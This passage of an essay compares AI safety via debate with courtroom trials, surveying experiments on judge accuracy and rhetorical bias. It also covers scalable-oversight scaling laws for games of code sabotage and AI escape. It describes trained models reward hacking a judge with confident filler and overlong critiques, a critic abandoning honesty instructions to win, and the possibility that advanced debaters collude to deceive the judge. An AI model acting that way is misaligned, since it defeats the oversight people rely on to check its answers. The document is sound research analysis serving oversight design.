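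No published experiment seems to have measured how the judge's accuracy changes as the gap in ability between the debaters widens. Such an experiment would need one strong model, several weaker ones and a set of questions with known answers. The strong model would defend the right answer in half the debates, and the researchers would report the judge's accuracy separately for each half. An overall average could hide that the judge does very well when the strong model defends the right answer and very badly when it defends the wrong one.

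### An advantage in rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had the same facts. In most of the debates, the researchers gave one side an advantage in presentation by rewriting its argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust a longer or more technical-sounding case.

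The 369 judges each read one debate without seeing the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Their choices were:

| Side with the rewritten case | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Chose the second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% | 29% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% | 33% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% | 50% |

Of the 297 people who read a rewritten case, 174 (59%) chose the side that had it. Liu and colleagues estimate that the rewriting moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards that side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. That estimate is half the difference between the 67% and 50% in the table. Compared with the unaltered debates, rewriting the first speaker's case did not increase that speaker's share of judges, while rewriting the second speaker's case raised that speaker's share from 29% to 50%. These techniques may mainly help a side that is otherwise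 losing, but 72 judges are too few to establish that.

The rewriting helped the culprit's accuser about as often as it helped the other side, so overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at about 52% compared with 51% in the unaltered debates. These judges therefore did barely better than chance even when the debaters were evenly matched.

Speaking order mattered at least as much as rhetoric. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. The first speaker does not always have the advantage. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater did better when it moved second. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. Unlike a difference in ability, an advantage from speaking order is easy to remove by running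 each debate in both orders.

Two design choices limit what the 8.6 points can show about debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so they tested techniques that had already worked on an AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out what the other side was doing, which is the protection debate is supposed to provide.

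Judges who relied on inconsistencies in the story or testimony seemed harder to sway. Among judges who explained their decision after reading a rewritten case, 2 of the 8 who relied on such inconsistencies chose the rewritten side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight is a very small group, and all of them had read the easiest of the four stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence named the culprit more often than others did (77% against 46%), but were just as likely to choose the rewritten side.

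Recognising the technique may also help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly said which side was slanted had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But they were asked about slant after deciding the case, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it slanted.

### A critic with the easier job

Two debaters can be unequal even when the same model plays both, because one role may be easier than the other. This happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model tries many answers and learns to repeat those that another model, the judge, rewards. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

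They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. There were three versions:

- **One player.** Alice submits a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour.
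- **Debate.** Bob, played by the same model, criticises Alice's solution before the vote. His reward is the share of votes she fails to get.
- **Answer key.** Alice gets a reward only if her answer matches the correct one. This shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

On problems the model had not trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with one player, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between one player and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this modest gain, because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

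A more important difference appeared later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak in the debate version but fell in the one-player version, even as Alice's rewards kept rising, because she had learned to add confident claims and other persuasive material that the judge accepted. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so keeping it near the peak may matter much more than two extra points.

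Early runs, which had no limit on length, lacked this balance. Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer until he won on almost every problem, exploiting the judge's tendency to trust long criticisms. He and Alice had the same abilities, so his advantage came from his role. He had the last word, and he only had to make the judge doubt her answer.

Kenton and colleagues then penalised Bob for going over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This restored the balance, although he still occasionally dominated at 150 words. But Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake, which is the kind a weak judge most needs explained. Kenton and colleagues think that without some kind of restriction, debate training will normally teach the players to exploit the judge.

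Telling Bob to be honest did not restrain him. One set of instructions told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. Whatever his instructions, he earned more reward by defeating Alice. Alschuler similarly doubted that asking lawyers to be more truthful would work while clients pay them to win.

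### How an extra round helped a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to accuse Alice of mistakes she had not made, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge did better, and her accuracy nearly reached its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, letting Alice reply made no difference.

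Alice's replies were not especially careful. She became more aggressive and accused Bob of misconduct, but the exchange still seemed to refocus the judge on the mathematics. A right of reply can apparently make up for some weakness in the judge even when neither side behaves well.

In other early experiments, Kenton and colleagues used a critic that did not learn alongside Alice, and training went no better than it did without a critic. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent has to keep up. It seems to conflict with Gould and colleagues' finding that an ordinary critic was enough, but their proposer had only 20 attempts in which to get ahead. Alice trained for much longer and may have improved so much that her critic was no longer useful.

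A better critic also needs a judge able to follow its arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for matching the answer key, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment, according to Kenton and colleagues. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems. The model could already solve most of them before training, so Wells and colleagues had to limit how much it reasoned to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for winning has few real mistakes to point out, which may be why it invented some.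 Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

### Debaters far ahead of the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between advocates and judge. They had models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop a usually more capable opponent from deceiving or escaping it. They rated each model's skill in each role. If the Guard's rating is *d* points lower than its opponent's, then:

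Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent, 24% against one rated 200 points higher and 9% against one rated 400 points higher. But a model's skill at a particular game does not rise in step with its general ability. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, generally more capable models were better judges on the main set of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a judge. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters because the debaters work against each other.

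They then calculated how well supervision would work in stages, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% in detecting sabotage in computer code and 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt by an AI system. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time.

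Debate's lead is probably smaller than it looks, since a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to their earlier tests and concluded that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge's capability exceeds some threshold.

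### A person arguing against an AI

People may sometimes have to argue against an AI system, for example to warn a judge that its answer is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest that the person would usually be the weaker advocate. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with either a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of people did:

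| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI limited to human speed and length | 43 | 0.0 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

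The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. The human debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words at a human pace, its lead disappeared. In 2023, people had presented more evidence than the AI, with Michael and colleagues' human debaters quoting nearly three times as much new text per round as GPT-4.

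In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that can compete against human opponents in a full two-team policy debate. They report that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence.

Neither study shows that a judge would reach the wrong answer after hearing a person and an AI disagree. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants each talked to only one persuader, with no one to correct the AI, and policy opinions have no agreed correct answers. A person who is right and can cite evidence the judge can check might do considerably better than these debaters did. Limits on length and speed would make the contest more equal, as Bob's word limit did, but they would also restrict an AI that was right. In the debates about hidden stories, judges gained most from verified quotations, and a 50-word reply has room for very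 few.

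## Courtroom and AI debate compared

No court can give both parties the same lawyer, but an AI debate can put the same model on both sides. Michael and colleagues think this might spare debate some of the familiar faults of trials. They list five complaints that critics make about litigation:

- The more skilful advocate has an advantage.
- American prosecutors have more money than the defence, easier access to the crime scene, and the help of police and forensic laboratories.
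- Each side can hold evidence back before trial and ambush the other.
- Trials are so slow and expensive that some clients accept plea bargains against their own interests.
- Partisans distort the facts, for example by the way they handle witnesses.

They suggest that using the same model on both sides may remove differences in skill and information, and that long debates are more practical between machines. They leave open whether a judge who weighs two opposing versions of the facts will reliably find the truth. They don't use an AI system as a neutral investigator, as in inquisitorial procedure, because somebody would first have to train it to seek the truth, which is the problem they want debate to solve.

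| | Common-law trial | Typical AI debate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues which side | Lawyers argue for their clients | Researchers assign the answers, or let one debater choose |
| How the rules seek equality | Minimum standard for defence lawyers, some disclosure | Two copies of one model, equal word limits |
| Who holds the evidence | Parties, police and witnesses, unevenly | Both debaters; the judge may see only quotations |
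| What a liar risks | Prosecution for perjury, loss of credibility | Losing the debate |
| What the judge may ask | A professional judge may question witnesses; jurors rarely do | Often nothing; in some versions, anything |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The prosecution or the plaintiff | Usually neither side |
| Whether anyone can check the decision | Rarely | Yes, if there is an answer key |
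| Whether the case can run again | Occasionally, with older memories | As often as researchers like |

Courtroom and AI debate also differ in purpose. Gideon could object that the state had a lawyer and he didn't, even if the verdict was right. An AI debater has no client who could object, so equality matters there only if it makes the judge more accurate. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts can also tolerate scattered errors, but correct verdicts in other cases don't help an innocent man in prison. Errors that consistently reward the same trick are more serious because the model will learn it.

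### The same model on both sides

Using two copies of a model equalises ability, but one copy defends a truth and the other a falsehood, and models are often worse at defending falsehoods. GPT-4 was much less convincing in 2023 when it argued for the wrong answer, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar tendency. To guard against this, Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into expressing the same view in different words.

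A weak dishonest debater may make debate look safer than it is. If the judge is right because that debater argues poorly, the judge's accuracy could fall once somebody trains a model that lies well. Michael and colleagues warn developers not to weaken the dishonest side, since the honest side would then get no practice against strong lies.

The dishonest side can have an advantage too. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that a dishonest debater would break a problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking that breakdown than when they presented their own. The team therefore had both debaters present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's.

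Copies also tend to miss the same errors. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why agreement between such advisers can be worth very little. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers agree with the guru, a listener learns nothing beyond what the guru's own opinion told him. In general, if a first expert supports a claim and a second agrees:

weight of both opinions = weight of the first opinion × (chance the second agrees if the claim is true / chance the second agrees if it is false)

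The weight of an expert's opinion is how many times more likely the expert is to hold it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a model that supports it is right 80% of the time. Its opinion has a weight of 4. A second copy of the model checks the claim and agrees 95% of the time when it is true, but also 80% of the time when it is false. Its agreement raises the probability that the claim is true only from 80% to about 83%. A different model that agrees 95% of the time when the claim is true and 20% when it is false would raise the probability to 95%.

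In most debates the second copy has to disagree, so the judge never hears this empty agreement. But the copy still has to find a flaw that it might have missed in its own work. Two different models should share fewer blind spots, though they will rarely be equally capable. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used uneven pairs. A judge might still do better if a debater faces a somewhat weaker opponent that makes different mistakes, rather than an exact copy of itself.

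Matching the debaters does not make the judge competent either. In the 2023 human debates, two judges decided 36 debates between them and got every one right. The better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% across all the debates. Picking out the best judges afterwards exaggerates the difference, but all the judges heard debaters from the same small group. In 29% of the wrongly decided debates, the dishonest debater exploited the judge's mistaken intuition, and an equally well-informed opponent failed to correct it.

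### Disclosure, lies and witnesses

Courts can force a party to hand over documents. Two copies of an AI model that have read the same story have nothing to disclose to each other, but the judge still sees only what they choose to quote. Judges in the human debates saw 3.5% of the story on average. Peter Brett's complaint about trials also applies here, because even matched advocates will never supply a passage that neither wants the judge to see. The closest equivalent to compelled disclosure would be letting the judge demand any page, which would probably help most in consultancy, where no opponent can quote what the consultant leaves out.

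In court, one person usually argues and another testifies. A witness who lies under oath risks prison, and a lawyer may not knowingly use false testimony. An AI debater both argues and testifies, and its only penalty for lying is usually losing the debate. Under the 2018 debate proposal, judges were supposed to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story they were debating. Their judges still tended to decide strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, but some reached the wrong verdict because the dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one had lied.

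Something similar happened at Gideon's retrial, when Fred Turner made the jury think the witness Henry Cook had lied about a felony conviction. The more heavily a judge punishes lies, the more a debater gains from a false accusation of lying. A court can reduce this danger by trying perjury separately, with its own evidence and burden of proof, although the perjury trial comes too late to help the jury in the original case.

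Barnes and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of witnesses by letting a debater cross-examine copies of the opponent. In one of their puzzles, the debaters argue about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. Suppose the dishonest debater says it rises because a cube with a bubble displaces less water. That reason is true if he means less than a solid cube of the same size would displace, but false if he means less than the volume of water the cube will melt into. He can use the true meaning when challenged and the false one when he draws his conclusion.

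The honest debater can now put the question "Less than what?" to several copies of the opponent as it was just after making the claim. The copies can't communicate:

- If they all give the true meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow.
- If they all give the false meaning, the honest debater can refute it.
- If they disagree, he can quote the contradiction to the judge.

Courts do something similar when they keep a witness out of the room until he testifies, so that he can't fit his story to what others have said. But no court can question ten copies of one witness, none of whom has heard the previous questions. The team could only approximate this with human debaters, for example by having two people play each side. In theory, the rule extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a complexity class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

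### Appeals, answer keys and repetition

A convicted defendant has a strong reason to look for mistakes in his trial, and he can raise them on appeal. The losing side of an AI debate normally has no way to challenge the decision. Researchers can give the same transcript to a stronger judge or a larger panel, but outside an experiment they have to guess which decisions to review.

In an experiment, researchers can check every decision against an answer key. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer as soon as each debate ended, so the judges could learn from their mistakes. A trial judge seldom finds out whether he was right about the facts, and may repeat the same error for a whole career.

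The answer keys are imperfect. In about 13% of their ratings, the debaters called the official answer ambiguous or wrong. More importantly, developers most need supervision on questions that have no answer key, and success on checkable questions may not carry over to those without a key.

Courts also can't repeat trials as quickly as researchers can repeat AI debates. Carro and colleagues presented each debate in both orders, which produced 200 debates from 100 questions, and collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges but only 507 from people. Human judgement remains slow and expensive even when the debaters are machines. Thousands of decisions about the same 100 questions are also weak evidence about different questions.

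### A party without a lawyer, and consultancy

Consultancy resembles a trial in which only one party has a lawyer, because the judge has to do the absent advocate's questioning. Michael and colleagues describe some judges who drew out the decisive evidence through careful questioning, as English judges hoped to do when they acted as counsel for the prisoner. But this questioning was also where judges in consultancy most often went wrong.

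The parallel is imperfect, because a party without a lawyer can still be present and know the facts. Michael Turner could have told the South Carolina court about his finances if the judge had asked. In consultancy, only the consultant knows the other side's case, and may be hiding it. Consultancy is therefore closer to a surveillance application or a default judgment than to Gideon's first trial.

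Researchers also assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, whereas prosecutors presumably charge the right person much more often than that. We therefore can't use the figures from consultancy to estimate how many verdicts are wrong when a defendant has no lawyer.

### Handicapping the stronger side

The detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues resemble criminal trials more closely than most AI experiments do. The debaters reconstruct the scene, then argue, then rebut. They may interpret the evidence but not invent any. However, the judge knows that one of two suspects did it and has to name one. A jury trying one defendant can acquit because the evidence is weak, without deciding who else was responsible.

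That option gives the burden of proof its force, but an ordinary debate between two answers has no obvious place for it. Barnes and colleagues' rules put the burden on the critic, which let a dishonest debater win with an obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues mention the opposite rule as a fallback, under which the judge decides only when one side has positively proved its answer. That rule is safer against obfuscated arguments but leaves more questions undecided.

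Putting a heavier burden of proof on the stronger side helps the weaker side, and so does limiting the stronger side's words. In Pesendorfer's model, the heavier burden leads the stronger side to present more evidence, whereas a word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues imposed on Bob, their critic, leaves room for less. A word limit would therefore be a poor remedy when one side is better at finding evidence.

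Telling the judge to accept Alice's solution unless Bob identifies a specific false step would be closer to the burden of proof. Bob could then use as many words as he needed. But the judge would have to recognise a false step, and a judge who trusts long criticisms may be unable to.

### Rules about what the judge may hear

Two recent works of legal scholarship on AI draw mainly on other parts of the law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law can act as a "coach" for AI systems, because law has long been used to make one person serve another's aims. An assistant with a duty of loyalty, for example, would not book its user a worse hotel room to earn its developer a higher commission. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Boeglin co-wrote, explores how AI systems could follow legal rules, principles and methods more generally. Loyalty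 is an awkward model for a debater, however, because Frankel thought lawyers' loyalty to their clients was one reason they so often obstruct the search for truth.

The forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* makes the most direct comparison with trial procedure. It starts from the American Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally admit anything relevant but make many exceptions because jurors are fallible. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The rules also restrict evidence of a person's character, second-hand statements, and the use of past convictions to attack a witness. They did not govern Gideon's trial, which was in a Florida court, but an attack based on past convictions did the most damage to Cook there.

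The post suggests that developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate. Some would be easy to remove, such as remarks like "The judge is convinced", which the model submitting solutions learned to add in one of the training runs by Kenton and colleagues. A mediator would have to be much more capable to spot a subtle argument built from true statements, and if it could do so reliably, it might be better than the judge at deciding the debate.

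A commenter on the post also asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved towards truth, when legal systems have other aims and rule-makers can be wrong about what misleads people. The reply was that the law mostly pursues its other aims through other means, such as time limits and the standard of reasonable doubt. That answers the point about other aims better than the point about mistaken rule-makers. AI developers have the advantage of being able to test a rule before adopting it, by running the same debates with and without the forbidden argument.

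### Jurors, experts and weak judges

A juror hearing two rival scientists has much the same difficulty as a weak judge hearing two strong models. Goldman asks how someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another, and he considers five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence about the experts | For a juror | For the judge of two AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Often too technical to assess | Almost all the judge has |
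| Agreement from other experts | Depends on whom the parties call | More copies add little |
| Credentials and ratings | May be impressive on both sides | The same for both |
| Interests and biases | A party often pays each expert | Equal and opposite by design |
| Track record | No chance to investigate it | Measurable, but the same for both |

Equality therefore removes most of the clues, other than the arguments, that the judge could use to decide which side to trust, a problem courts rarely face. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best clue. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day will be able to. Developers can test models in the same way, on questions whose answers come out later. When two copies of one model debate, the results show how far to trust the model or the whole procedure, but not which copy is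 right this time.

Equality also makes the arguments more informative. Goldman says a novice can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and he treats this as a sign of greater expertise. Two copies of the same model have the same expertise, so a difference in their performance must come from something else, such as luck, speaking order or one of them defending the truth.

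Suppose the honest side performs better in 80% of debates between equals. A judge who always sides with the better performer is then right 80% of the time. Now suppose one debater is stronger, and performs better in 90% of debates when it is honest and 60% when it is not. The same judge is right 90% of the time when the stronger debater is honest and 40% of the time when it is dishonest. If each debater is honest in half the debates, the judge is right 65% of the time overall.

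Performance is a risky guide to the truth even when both sides are equally capable. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that a witness is well coached. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that a witness's manner is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial systems. Training a model to win debates creates the same incentive to seem convincing.

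*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to this literature, shares Goldman's view that a novice has little hope of settling the experts' question for himself. Many debate protocols still rely on the novice to settle a small part of it. The debaters narrow the dispute to one expense claim or one verified quotation, which the novice can check without becoming an expert. A juror hearing two scientists seldom gets that much help, because the lawyers have no duty to find the smallest point on which the experts disagree.

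Narrowing the dispute works only if the experts' knowledge can be broken into parts that a novice can understand. Michael and colleagues doubt that all of it can. Some experts have learned from thousands of examples and can't explain exactly how they know what they know. Two equally good radiologists may disagree about a shadow on a scan and point to the same few millimetres without helping a juror tell who is right.
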